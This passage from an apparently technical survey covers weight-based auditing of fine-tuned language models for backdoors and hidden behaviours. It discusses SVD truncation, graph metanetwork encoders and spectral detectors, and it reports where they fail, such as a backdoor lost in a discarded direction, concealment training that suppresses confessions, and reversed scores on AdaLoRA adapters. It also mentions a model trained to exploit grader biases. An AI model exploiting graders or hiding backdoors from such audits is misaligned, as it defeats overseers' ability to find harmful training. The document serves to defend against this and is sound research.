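Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant bias comes from overfitting. If every training example is about cake baking, the model can lower its loss by representing cake baking whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference vector with those of the starting model. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested, so the bias had been useful there. Loss on ordinary text fell in two of the three, so the bias had made those two models worse at predicting it.

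They then added ordinary web text to the fine-tuning data for three false-fact organisms on each of three small models, keeping the 40,000 fine-tuning documents fixed. Adding 4,000 ordinary samples weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with 80,000, steered text was about as unrelated to the fine-tuning data as unsteered text. On Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the baseline with the first 4,000 samples, but the model also absorbed the false facts less well. The other two models also absorbed them less well, but the decline was smaller.

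Fine-tuning that resembled ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. Training vision-language models for a specialised domain, which is narrower than chat training but broader than teaching one false fact, left a partial trace.

These measurements are of activations, but the weight delta produces the activation differences, so a detector that takes weights as input could exploit the same bias. The organisms used to train LoRAcles probably have this bias, because each was trained on a small set of documents about one topic. A detector could then score well on new organisms by finding each one's constant theme, which a broadly trained frontier model may not have.

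Minder and colleagues repeated the analysis with the original pretrained model as the starting point, so that the difference included the developer's whole chat training as well as the false-fact training. The agent's grades did not change significantly on five false-fact organisms for each of two models. This result is more hopeful for auditors who worry about late tampering, because it shows that a narrow fine-tune at the end of training can stand out even when the difference includes the chat training before it. But Minder and colleagues conclude that the organisms' traces are artificially strong. A behaviour learned as a small part of broad post-training would not leave such strong traces.

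### Fitting a full delta into an adapter's format

A LoRAcle accepts a fixed number of directions from each matrix, and a full-parameter delta usually has far more. The *LoRAcle* model card handles this by subtracting the base and applying a truncated singular value decomposition, which keeps only the 16 strongest pieces:

ΔW₁₆ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ₁₆u₁₆v₁₆ᵀ.

The result can be written as two thin matrices B and A and processed like an adapter. No matrix of rank 16 or less is closer to ΔW, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. That sum equals σ₁₇² + σ₁₈² + …, so the error depends on how quickly the singular values fall. The table gives the share of a delta's squared size that is kept for three invented patterns of singular values in a matrix with 2,048 directions.

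| Pattern of singular values | Share kept by the top 16 |
|---|---|
| σₖ proportional to 1/k | 96% |
| σₖ proportional to 1/√k | 41% |
| All equal | 0.8% |

An auditor who has both the target model and its base can calculate this share exactly. For the rank-16 organisms in the LoRAcle's training set, it is 100% in the attention matrices, so the interpreter was never trained on inputs with missing attention directions.

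The interpreter did train on truncated updates elsewhere. Its base, Qwen3-Coder-30B, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 128 alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only eight for each token. The card's developers treat the experts' updates as one large matrix and keep its top 16 directions, although 128 rank-16 updates can together span all 2,048 directions. They warn against averaging the experts' updates first, which mostly cancels them and shrinks the signal about a hundredfold.

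### A rare behaviour in a discarded direction

Truncating a delta can preserve nearly all of its size and still remove a behaviour completely. Suppose post-training changes a matrix in four directions, three for ordinary behaviour and one for a backdoor. For an input x, direction k contributes σₖ(vₖ·x) to the output, where vₖ·x measures how strongly x points along vₖ. For an ordinary prompt, vₖ·x is 1 for each of the first three directions and 0 for the fourth. The backdoor's trigger raises the fourth value to 8.

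| Learned behaviour | Singular value | Change on an ordinary prompt | Change on a triggered prompt | Triggered prompt, rank-3 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite tone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Numbered lists | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Longer answers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Backdoor | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The rank-3 version keeps (36 + 16 + 9)/62, or 98.4%, of the squared size. But it drops the backdoor entirely, even though the backdoor causes the largest change when the trigger is present. A singular value measures the response to an input of standard length along its direction, not how strongly real prompts point that way or how harmful the response is. The example assumes that the backdoor has its own direction. If it shared part of its direction with a common behavior, truncation would keep part of the backdoor.

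Something similar happened in a real model that attackers had poisoned during reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhong and Raghunathan found a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. That direction was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so it would reach an interpreter that keeps the top 16 directions but not one that keeps the top ten.

ceselder tested how the number of directions affects an interpreter for Qwen3-14B, using the 56 AuditBench models.

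| Directions kept per matrix | Models with at least one correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 or 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 16 |
| 16 or 32 | 20 |
| 48 | 24 |
| 64 | 18 |

Giving the interpreter more directions generally helped, but performance dropped at 64, possibly because its training had never included more than 32. The AuditBench models are adapters, each with one hidden behaviour. A full-parameter delta with thousands of behaviours would presumably need more directions, but each direction takes up hundreds of positions in the prompt.

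Truncation can also help an auditor. The post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* reduces every matrix in an AuditBench adapter to its single strongest direction, runs the resulting model and asks it to confess. An agent that studied the answers named the hidden behaviour in 85% to 98% of attempts for models that had learned it from synthetic documents, but in 18% to 38% for models that had learned it from transcripts. The post hypothesises that the strongest direction encodes the behaviour and weaker ones encode the training not to confess, so truncation removes the concealment.

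That hypothesis is unverified, and there is another explanation for the gap. Before the concealment training, models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and those trained on transcripts 10.5%, so undoing the concealment would have raised the second group's confession rate much less.

The method did poorly on a model trained to exploit 52 biases of an automated grader. The agent had ten guesses and identified none of the biases at rank 1, three at rank 2 and three at rank 3. The model's deltas were spread over more directions than those of the AuditBench models, as one would expect from training that taught many behaviours.

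### Adapter-trained interpreters on full fine-tunes

*LoRAcles* reports that interpreters trained on adapters can describe some behaviours from the weights of a full-parameter fine-tune, so some information survives the conversion. This is evidence against the strongest reading of the intruder-dimension result, which is that a detector trained on adapters would be useless for full-parameter fine-tunes.

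The experiments with full fine-tuning changed the rank of the update but kept its content as narrow as before. *Qwen3-14B Full-FT Subliminal & Taboo Organisms*, by cds-jb, is a small collection of Qwen3-14B models with every parameter trained, released for the paper's comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. One of them had learned the guessing game with "cloud" as its secret word, so its delta was full-rank but reflected only one trained behaviour. The introspector of Goel and colleagues also worked on fully fine-tuned models, each of which had learned a single favourite topic.

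The breadth of a frontier model's post-training is probably the harder problem. LoRAcles mostly bring out the most salient change, which in a model organism is the planted behaviour. In a frontier model, the most salient change might be that it answers questions instead of continuing text, or that it reasons step by step. An interpreter could describe such changes correctly without helping the auditor.

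### Making organisms more realistic

Auditors can respond by building better model organisms. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning data while checking that the model still learns the intended behaviour. Without this check, a detector's training set could include organisms labelled with behaviours they never learned.

Shenoy and colleagues took several precautions of this kind, citing Minder's work. They trained their rare-quirk organisms mostly on harmless chat and showed the quirk in only a small fraction of examples. For other categories, they either rewrote answers that stated the hidden rule outright or added examples in which the trigger did not match. The resulting introspector worked on AuditBench, so a useful detector can be trained on organisms made with mixed data. But the AuditBench adapters are narrow, so this result does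 not show how well the introspector would work on a full post-training run.

A single organism can also learn several behaviours, as some of Shenoy's and the averaged ones of Boëlle and colleagues do. The broadest test is the grader-exploiting model, which was trained with a combination of synthetic documents, demonstrations and preference training. The introspector that found 16 of this model's 52 biases had been trained to report only one behaviour per model. Training on organisms labelled with dozens of behaviours might do better, though that is still far fewer than the thousands a frontier model may learn in post-training.

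Weight-based methods have been tested less on models trained by reinforcement learning. The WeightWatch monitor detected triggers in models poisoned this way, but it is not trained on a population of models. Shenoy and colleagues made most of their organisms by supervised training on answers the base model wrote when instructed to show the behaviour. Training hundreds of organisms by reinforcement learning would take more compute because each model must generate many answers to be graded during training. We don't yet know how well an introspector would perform on a target trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

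### Smaller deltas from consecutive checkpoints

A developer can also make the target's delta more like an organism's by using the change between consecutive checkpoints, which may cover only a few hundred training steps.

This works well if the harmful behaviour entered during a short period. If its training examples are scattered evenly through the run, every interval contains the same mixture of data, so no interval isolates the behaviour. Random variation could even make short intervals worse than the full run. If the lasting effect of training grows in proportion to the number of steps, and random fluctuation grows with the square root of that number, an interval covering a hundredth of the run would contain a hundredth of the lasting change but a tenth of the fluctuation. Its signal-to-noise ratio would be a tenth of the full run's.

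The existing evidence concerns whole training stages. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the model before starting the next. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, so each stage of adapter training leaves its own changes in the weights. Full fine-tuning on the same sequence of tasks largely preserved the original directions, which would give an auditor less to find.

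In the personal blog post *SVD and VPD*, bigsnarfdude reports that supervised fine-tuning gave an early layer of a language model a direction related to deference to authority, and that later preference training made large changes at right angles to that direction. That would be a reason to examine each stage of post-training separately, though one blogger's analysis is weak evidence.

No published study seems to have tested a detector trained on model organisms on successive checkpoints from a real post-training run. OLMo would suit such a test because its fine-tuning data is public, so researchers could compare the detector's description of each interval between checkpoints with the data used in that interval.

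## Encoders that accept transformers of any size

Most of the detectors described so far are tied to one base model or architecture. An architecture-agnostic encoder would remove that restriction. This neural network turns the weights of any transformer, whatever its depth and width, into a fixed-length list of numbers, which a classifier can then label. Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* that the largest models have the fewest checkpoints because they cost the most to train, so an encoder should ideally learn from small networks and then work on large ones.

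Saying that an encoder handles transformers of "any size" can mean that it runs on a model of any depth and width and returns an output, or that what it learned on one architecture also holds on another, so that the output is correct. The first is easy to achieve. For example, the average of all of a network's weights can be computed for any network, but it is almost useless for finding a backdoor. The second needs evidence from models whose sizes were absent from training.

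### Different weights, same function

Siblings mostly share one arrangement of their weights, but an encoder for many architectures has to cope with weight-space symmetries, the changes to a network's weights that leave its function intact. Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output,

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(−2x),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The incoming weights are (1, −2) and the outgoing weights are (3, 5). Swapping the two neurons turns them into (−2, 1) and (5, 3). Both versions output 10 when x is −1, and they agree on every other input, yet all four positions now hold a different number. A layer with 64 hidden neurons has 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, equivalent orderings.

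Attention adds a larger family of changes. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which scores how relevant one word is to another by computing xW_qW_kᵀyᵀ, where the row vectors x and y represent the two words. The query matrix W_q and the key matrix W_k affect the score only through the product W_qW_kᵀ. For any invertible matrix G, a developer could therefore replace W_q with W_qG and W_k with W_k(G⁻¹)ᵀ, and the score would not change because G cancels. The table shows this for G = (1, 1; 0, 1), with a semicolon between rows.

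| | W_q | W_k | W_qW_kᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2; 3, 4) | (1, 0; 0, 1) | (1, 2; 3, 4) |
| After inserting G | (1, 3; 3, 7) | (1, 0; −1, 1) | (1, 2; 3, 4) |

There are infinitely many choices of G, so no encoder could learn all the equivalent versions by seeing examples of each.

An encoder that gives the same output for all equivalent weights removes the difficulty. Its output also stays the same if an attacker reorders a model's hidden units to disrupt a subtraction of weights.

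### The symmetries of a complete language model

*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) lists the weight-space symmetries of a whole decoder-only transformer, the usual design for models that generate text one token at a time. Each layer of such a model reads the residual stream, a shared list of d numbers per token, and adds its result to it.

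| Part of the model | Change that leaves the function intact |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Reorder the tokens in the input and output tables together |
| Residual stream | Reorder its d features in the same way in every layer |
| Query and key matrices of a head | Insert an invertible matrix and its inverse |
| Value and output matrices of a head | Insert another invertible matrix and its inverse |
| Heads of one layer | Reorder them |
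| Feed-forward neurons of one layer | Reorder them |

The vocabulary change preserves the function once the tokens have been relabelled to match. In symbols, the whole set is

S_V × S_d × ∏ [((GL(d_k) × GL(d_v)) ≀ S_H) × S_F],

with one factor in square brackets for each layer. Here Sₙ stands for the orderings of n things and GL(n) for the invertible n × n matrices. V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, H the number of heads, F the number of feed-forward neurons, and d_k and d_v are the widths of a head's key and value matrices. The sign ≀ means that each head gets its own pair of invertible matrices and that the heads can then change places.

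The list leaves out some symmetries, as Wolanowsky and colleagues acknowledge. For example, doubling a normalisation layer's scale and shift and halving the weights that follow leaves the model's output unchanged. The list also includes symmetries that many current models lack. Llama and Qwen models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on each word's position, and this rotation sits between W_q and W_k. A matrix G then cancels only if it commutes with the rotation, so two such models can have the same product W_qW_kᵀ and still behave differently.

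### Turning a transformer into a graph

The approach goes back to Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, who represented a network as a graph with neurons as nodes and one edge for each parameter. A second network, a graph neural network, then reads the graph. It gives every node and edge a short list of numbers and updates these lists for several rounds. In each round, a node collects messages from its neighbours, roughly as

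hᵢ ← ψ(hᵢ, meanⱼ φ(hⱼ, eᵢⱼ)),

where hᵢ is the list at node i, eᵢⱼ is the list on the edge between i and j, and φ and ψ are small learned functions. The same two functions serve every edge and node, so the size of the graph doesn't matter. The order of the nodes doesn't matter either, because an average ignores order. A final average over the graph gives a list of fixed length.

This handles reordered neurons automatically, but the graph has to allow exactly the reorderings that preserve the function. Lim and colleagues let all the heads of a layer share nodes, so their graph also treats some models as equivalent when they are not, such as two that differ by an exchange of single dimensions between heads. Wolanowsky and colleagues build a more careful graph:

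1. One node stands for each token in the vocabulary and one for each residual feature. The edges between them carry the input table.
2. Each normalisation layer gets two nodes, one for scale and one for shift, with edges to the features.
3. Each attention head gets its own copy of the d feature nodes. Edges into the copy carry the entries of W_qW_kᵀ, and edges out of it carry the entries of the product of the value and output matrices.
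4. Coupling edges, which carry no parameter, join feature 1 in one layer to feature 1 in the next, feature 2 to feature 2, and so on. A reordering of the features must then be the same throughout the model.
5. A head node connects to all d nodes of its head. Without it, feature 1 could switch from head A to head B while feature 2 stayed behind.
6. The feed-forward neurons get a node each, with edges for the two matrices around them.
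7. The output table leads to a second set of vocabulary nodes, and coupling edges tie these to the first set.

Every node also has a label for its layer and type, and every edge has a label for its type. Wolanowsky and colleagues prove that, if the attention matrices have full rank, two models produce the same graph, apart from the order of the nodes, exactly when the listed symmetries turn one model into the other. The graph therefore loses only the information about which of the equivalent versions it came from, though the graph neural network that processes it may lose more.

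The steps above describe the exact variant, GMT-GL, whose weakness is the size of the products. A head's query and key matrices hold 2·d·d_k numbers, while their product holds d², which is H/2 times as many when there are H heads of width d/H. The permutation-only variant, GMT-P, keeps the four attention matrices separate and gives each parameter its own edge. It accounts for reordering the dimensions inside a head but not for inserting a general matrix G. It needs no head nodes because the weight edges already connect the parts of each head.

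Both variants accept transformers of any depth, width and number of heads, but only of this design. A mixture-of-experts model, for instance, also has a router that picks the experts, so the graph would need new parts to represent it.

### Predicting a model's training text

Wolanowsky and colleagues trained two populations of small language models that read and write single characters.

| | Corpus-mixture population | Fine-tuning population |
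|---|---|---|
| Models | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Parameters | 91,000–150,000 | 3.8–5.1 million |
| Layers | 3 or 5 | 6 |
| Residual width | 64 | 320 |
| Heads | 1, 2 or 4 | 1, 2 or 4 |
| Feed-forward width | 64 | 320 or 640 |
| Training text | Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia, in varying proportions | Shakespeare; half the models then fine-tuned on Wikipedia |

In the first task, the encoder predicted the proportions of the three sources from the weights. The table reports the error as the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction, and as the average difference between predicted and true proportions.

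| Method | KL divergence | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered set of weights | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Weights as one long list | 0.264 | 0.195 |
| Graph of Lim and colleagues | 0.170 | 0.144 |
| Permutation-only graph | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Exact graph | 0.124 | 0.119 |

The proportions were drawn uniformly from all possible mixtures, so the expected error of a constant guess can be calculated. Guessing one third for each source every time gives an expected KL divergence of ln 3 − 5/6 ≈ 0.265 and an average difference of 16/81 ≈ 0.198. The two methods that ignore the network's structure had therefore learned essentially nothing. The graph encoders had learned something, though their predictions were still off by about 12 percentage points per source.

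The exact variant outperformed the permutation-only one by far less than the variation between training runs, so modelling the full query-key symmetry brought no clear benefit here. Wolanowsky and colleagues also compared their encoders with NFN-T, which handles that symmetry through specially designed layers but works for only one fixed architecture. On 500 models of identical shape, NFN-T had a KL divergence of 0.294, compared with 0.204 for both graph variants.

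### Detecting fine-tuning without the base

The second population was used to test whether an encoder can detect fine-tuning from a model's final weights, without access to the base model. Each fine-tuned model had rank-4 LoRA updates merged into a random subset of its weight matrices.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered set of weights | 0.578 | 50.0% |
| Weights as one long list | 0.624 | 50.0% |
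| Graph of Lim and colleagues | 0.936 | 83.7% |
| Permutation-only graph | 0.950 | 84.8% |
| Exact graph | 0.956 | 86.1% |

Another task was to mark which weights the fine-tuning had changed. The permutation-only graph labelled 95.2% of weights correctly, compared with 90.4% for the older graph and about 76% for the methods without structure. The exact graph could not be used for this task because its attention edges carry products instead of individual weights.

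Locating an update without the base model would be useful to an auditor who has only the final weights. But every update in this population was a LoRA adapter, so the encoder may have learned to spot intruder dimensions, which full fine-tuning rarely adds. The populations also contained no backdoors. An auditor already knows that a frontier model has been fine-tuned and needs to find out whether the fine-tuning taught it something harmful.

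Wolanowsky and colleagues also describe no experiment that tested their encoders on sizes absent from training. Their first population mixed three-layer and five-layer models, and their second varied the feed-forward width. A simple first test would have been to train on the three-layer models and test on the five-layer ones. Their results support the claim that the encoder accepts models of different shapes and can learn from a mixture of them.

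There are two reasons to expect the encoder to work less well on larger models. Each node's label includes its layer's position, so a model with 80 layers would have positions that were absent from the encoder's training data. Weights also tend to be smaller in wider models. Under the usual rule, the typical starting weight is proportional to one over the square root of the layer's width, so it is about a fifth as large at a width of 8,192 as at 320.

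### Training on narrow networks and testing on wide ones

In 2023, Lim and colleagues tested encoders on network sizes absent from the training data, using image classifiers with at most 88,000 parameters. The encoders predicted each classifier's accuracy from its weights. In one version, Lim and colleagues trained the encoders only on narrow networks and tested them on strictly wider ones. The table gives results for convolutional networks. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, while Kendall's τ measures only how well the encoder ranks the networks.

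| Encoder | R², familiar widths | R², wider networks | τ, familiar widths | τ, wider networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered set of weights | 0.778 | 0.741 | 0.697 | 0.683 |
| Convolution over the list of weights | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.876 | 0.760 |
| Graph | 0.978 | 0.891 | 0.915 | 0.870 |

All three encoders accept a network of any size. The convolutional encoder was nearly as good as the graph encoder on familiar widths, but its R² fell by more than half on unfamiliar ones. Its ranking of the networks held up much better, so many of its errors must have been in the level of its predictions. The level is what matters to an auditor with only one model, who has no other models to rank it against.

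On a more varied collection, which included small vision transformers, the graph encoder's R² fell from 0.975 to 0.768. Its predictions for wider networks were still informative but clearly less reliable.

Ma and colleagues set out to design encoders that generalise across widths. They start by noting that a wide network can compute exactly the same function as a narrow one. In the example above, duplicating both hidden neurons and halving their outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged and gives incoming weights (1, 1, −2, −2) and outgoing weights (1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5). The average outgoing weight drops from 4 to 2, so an encoder that averages raw weights would treat the two networks differently. If the encoder first multiplies each weight by the number of neurons feeding into its layer, the outgoing weights become (6, 10) in the narrow network and (6, 6, 10, 10) in the wide one, which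 both average 8.

Ma and colleagues change a graph encoder in three ways. They apply this rescaling, average messages instead of adding them up, and average the final results within each layer. Together, these changes guarantee that the encoder gives the same output for a network and its duplicated version.

Networks trained separately at different widths will rarely be exact copies, so the encoder should also give similar outputs for networks that compute nearly the same function. An ordinary graph encoder can apply any learned function to each weight separately, so small changes scattered over many weights may change the encoder's output a lot while barely affecting the network. Ma and colleagues' strictest version, the matrix-product encoder, uses each weight only as the original network does, to multiply the numbers that pass along it.

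Ma and colleagues trained each encoder on networks of the smallest width and tested it on wider ones, which had their own random starting weights. They trained some encoders to identify the picture that a small network had memorised, and others to predict the accuracy of an image classifier. On every dataset, the matrix-product encoder generalised best and the unmodified graph encoder worst. They trained some of the test networks with PyTorch's default settings and others under the maximal-update parameterization (μP), a set of rules for adjusting starting weights and learning rates so that narrow and wide networks learn in similar ways. The matrix-product encoder's score stayed almost flat up to 42 times the training width on μP networks, but declined on networks trained with default settings.

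They also prove a version of this result. Let Rₙ be the encoder's expected error on networks of width n. For μP networks of fixed depth, and a target that the encoder can represent, the largest gap between Rₙ and the error at any greater width,

sup over m ≥ n of |Rₙ − Rₘ|,

shrinks to zero as the training width n grows.

A model 42 times as wide as the larger ones in the study by Wolanowsky and colleagues would have a width of 13,440, which exceeds GPT-3's 12,288, so width alone may not be an insurmountable barrier. But GPT-3 has 96 layers, compared with six in those models, and Ma and colleagues leave depth to future work. Their experiments cover simple feed-forward and convolutional networks, not transformers. Their guarantee also assumes that the wide and narrow networks were trained with the same data, optimiser and number of steps. No frontier model shares all of these with a public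 collection of small models. A developer could come closer to meeting these conditions by using a scaled-down version of its own recipe to train a series of small models, some of them sabotaged.

### Canonical components of an adapter

An encoder can also remove a symmetry before learning begins, by converting all equivalent weights to one standard form. *W2T* (Han, Neri et al., 2026) does this for LoRA adapters. A LoRA update is the product BA of two thin matrices, and different pairs of matrices can give the same update, since BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A) for any invertible r × r matrix G. An encoder that reads B and A directly can therefore represent identical updates differently. PEFTGuard avoids this by multiplying B by A, but this makes the input much larger.

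W2T, short for "weight-to-token", uses the singular value decomposition of BA, which depends only on the product. It gets there without computing the full matrix. First it factorises B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and each R is only r × r. Then

BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ,

so it suffices to decompose the small matrix in brackets and multiply its singular vectors by Q_B and Q_A. In the tests by Han and colleagues, this took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 73 for decomposing the full product. A fixed convention settles the remaining ambiguity of sign, because reversing both directions of a component leaves it unchanged.

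Each component, with its output direction u, input direction v and singular value σ, becomes one token. Learned functions compress u and v, and σ sets their strength in the token, whereas a LoRAcle discards the singular values. One transformer combines the tokens of each matrix, and another combines the results into a single list of numbers for the adapter.

Han and colleagues trained all their language adapters on Llama-3.2-3B. W2T predicted the adapters' scores on a science quiz with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. The error was 0.43 for GLNet, an encoder with the symmetry built into its layers, and 0.77 to 1.29 for encoders that read B and A directly. Identifying which emotions appeared in an adapter's training text was much harder. W2T's AUROC was 0.61, while the others scored between 0.48 and 0.52. On adapters for an image generator, removing the standard form reduced accuracy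 far more than removing either transformer.

W2T does not solve the problem of size, because the functions that compress u and v expect directions of a fixed length. Han and colleagues say that their formulation assumes a fixed base and adapter layout. Their one test on another base went from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 1.5, two closely related versions of that image generator, with rank 8 in both cases. The AUROC was 0.892, compared with 0.893 for an encoder trained on version 1.5 itself. The standard form also does not remove the symmetries of the base, so if another base held the same features in a different order, the entries of u and v would be reordered too.

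### Chunks of weights and short summaries

SANE, which Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth published in 2024, handles networks of any size more directly. It cuts the weights into tokens of equal length and encodes them as a sequence, a part at a time, so a bigger network makes a longer sequence. Kabra and colleagues use a similar idea in Weight Oracles, where each token is a row of a matrix. Cutting weights into tokens does not account for their symmetries, and Wolanowsky and colleagues class SANE with the methods that ignore them.

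The five spectral statistics reduce a matrix of any size to five numbers. Reordering the matrix's rows or columns doesn't change them, and computing them from the product BA makes them independent of how the update is factored into B and A. They achieve this by discarding the directions u and v, which contain most of the information about what an update does.

Some symmetries still change the statistics. Doubling a query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but doubles the query matrix's leading singular value. A fixed number of features ensures that the classifier will run, but the same value can mean different things at different sizes. The highest possible spectral entropy is ln 16 ≈ 2.8 for a rank-16 update and ln 64 ≈ 4.2 for a rank-64 one, so a value of 2.7 means an evenly spread update at rank 16 and a fairly concentrated one at rank 64.

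### A trillion edges

The encodings differ enormously in size. The table compares their sizes for Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, a residual width of 8,192 and 64 query heads per layer. It assumes SANE-style tokens of 256 weights each and 16 directions from each of seven matrices per layer.

| Encoding | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Exact graph, attention products alone | 687 billion edges |
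| Permutation-only graph | 70 billion edges |
| Chunks of 256 weights | 270 million tokens |
| Strongest directions of the delta | 8,960 tokens |
| Five statistics per matrix of the delta | 2,800 numbers |

The permutation-only graph of a trillion-parameter model has a trillion edges. The largest models that Wolanowsky and colleagues encoded had about five million parameters, 200,000 times fewer. Even so, they needed a memory-saving technique to fit the graphs on 48-gigabyte graphics processors, and they trained the exact variant for at most 130 passes over the fine-tuning population instead of 400. They expect much larger models to need purpose-built methods. Lim and colleagues were more hopeful in 2023 because graph neural networks already existed for graphs with billions of edges, but they had not tried that scale themselves.

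Memory is the more obvious obstacle. The encoder of Wolanowsky and colleagues keeps 64 numbers for each edge. At two bytes per number, a model with a trillion edges would need 128 terabytes for these numbers, compared with two terabytes for its weights. Holding all the numbers at once would require 1,600 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Encoding a frontier model takes surprisingly little arithmetic. Updating an edge multiplies 192 numbers by a 192 × 64 matrix, which takes about 25,000 operations. Three rounds over a trillion edges take roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, or three minutes on one processor at the rate assumed earlier for training a population. In practice, moving the data would take much longer. But an edge's numbers depend only on its own weight and the two nodes it joins, so software could process the graph in pieces and recompute those numbers when needed. Encoding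 one frontier model is therefore probably feasible. Training the encoder on hundreds of models of that size would multiply the computation, and someone would first have to make those models.

Scale also weakens the signal. The encoder summarizes a model partly by averaging over all its edges. If a backdoor noticeably changes one edge in a million, the average moves by about a millionth of that change, which random differences between clean models could easily hide. The encoder also records the largest value, which could reveal a rare change. But the largest of a trillion ordinary values will usually exceed the largest of five million, so a classifier trained on small models might flag a clean frontier model simply because it is big.

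## Evidence on transfer to new adapter types, base models and scales

Any population of models an auditor could afford would differ from a frontier model in several ways at once, including the kind of update, the base model and the scale. Published experiments usually change one of these at a time. In a held-out-condition test, researchers train the detector without one condition, such as an adapter type, and then test it on that condition. Some papers call this zero-shot detection. Detectors have mostly done well in these tests when the change was small. Few studies have tried a new base model or a larger scale.

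### One spectrum per attention head

Pitzalis and colleagues ran the widest range of such tests, in August 2026, with a detector named Z-PEFT. It relies on spectral statistics, as the detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues does, but computes them separately for every attention head in every layer. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads per layer, and each head owns 128 of the 4,096 rows of the query update and 128 rows of the value update. If B_h holds the rows of B that belong to head h, that head's update is

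ΔW_h = B_h A.

Z-PEFT reduces the singular values of this block to 16 numbers. Eight are the largest singular values themselves, three measure the overall size of the update, and five describe the shape of the spectrum. One of the five is the stable rank,

r_s = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²,

which estimates how many directions carry most of the update. A spectrum of 3, 3, 2, 2 has a stable rank of 2.9, and a spectrum of 7, 1, 1, 1 has one of 1.06.

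Analyzing each head separately can reveal a change that a summary of the whole matrix would hide. Suppose every head has four singular values of 1, and a backdoor changes one head's values to 2, 0, 0 and 0. That head's energy concentration rises from 0.25 to 1, but the Frobenius norm of the whole matrix stays the same.

Z-PEFT also computes a spectrum for the sum of each head's query and value updates, giving three spectra per head. For Llama-2-7B, this makes 32 × 3 × 32 × 16 = 49,152 numbers, compared with about 1.07 billion in the input to PEFTGuard, the convolutional detector of Sun and colleagues. Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients turns the numbers into a score. A single Z-PEFT detector reached an AUROC of 0.999 in a closed-world test on 23 combinations of dataset, attack, adapter type and rank from PADBench.

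### New ranks and adapter types

To test Z-PEFT on unseen ranks, Pitzalis and colleagues held out each of nine adapter ranks between 8 and 2,048 in turn and trained on the other eight. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for every held-out rank up to 1,024 and 0.96 for rank 2,048. Seven of the nine tests were interpolations, since the training set included both lower and higher ranks. Ranks from 128 to 2,048 also differ less than they appear to, because a head's block has only 128 rows and so can't have more than 128 non-zero singular values.

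PEFTGuard transferred equally well across adapter ranks. Sun and colleagues trained it only on rank-256 adapters, and its AUROC was at least 0.995 on each of the eight other ranks. Introspectors have also transferred across ranks.

Z-PEFT and PEFTGuard also tested adapter methods absent from training. Z-PEFT trained on all the methods except the one under test, while PEFTGuard trained only on ordinary LoRA adapters.

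| Adapter method under test | How it differs from LoRA | Z-PEFT, AUROC | PEFTGuard, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | | 0.996 | in training |
| LoRA+ | B learns faster than A | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DoRA | Treats the size and direction of weights separately | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| QLoRA | Stores the base at 4-bit precision during training | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| AdaLoRA | Adjusts each matrix's rank during training | 0.263 | 0.000 |

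An AUROC of 0.263 is below the 0.5 expected from chance, which means the detector partly separates clean and backdoored adapters but usually ranks the clean ones higher. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.737, but an auditor would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to discover that the scores should be reversed.

PEFTGuard's 0.000 is the extreme case, in which every clean adapter outscored every backdoored one. Its accuracy was exactly 50%, which is possible with a completely reversed ranking only if the classifier gives every adapter the same label. An auditor therefore could not have used its labels to tell backdoored adapters from clean ones.

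A reversal like this can occur when the normal range of a feature changes. As a hypothetical example, suppose clean LoRA adapters have a stable rank of about 4 and backdoored ones about 2, so the classifier learns to treat low values as suspicious. If AdaLoRA's pruning lowers the stable rank of clean adapters to 1.5 while backdoored ones stay at 2, the classifier will score the clean ones as more suspicious. Both teams attribute the failure to AdaLoRA's changing rank. Pitzalis and colleagues add that stable rank is the dominant feature for AdaLoRA adapters when the training population includes them.

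The planted backdoors worked only 11% of the time with AdaLoRA, so the test changed the strength of the attack as well as the adapter type. The backdoored adapters still carried a clear trace, since both detectors classified AdaLoRA adapters perfectly after training on labelled examples.

Neither team tested its detector on fully fine-tuned models, whose updates differ from LoRA's even more than AdaLoRA's do.

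### New attacks

Z-PEFT generalized less well to unseen attacks than to most unseen ranks. Pitzalis and colleagues trained detectors on three of four attacks and tested each detector on the fourth, using the news-classification dataset AG News. The table also includes results from a stronger version of PEFTGuard that Sun and colleagues had tested on the same four attacks.

| Attack left out | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | PEFTGuard, stronger version | Single-layer spectral detector |
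|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
| Rare word | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
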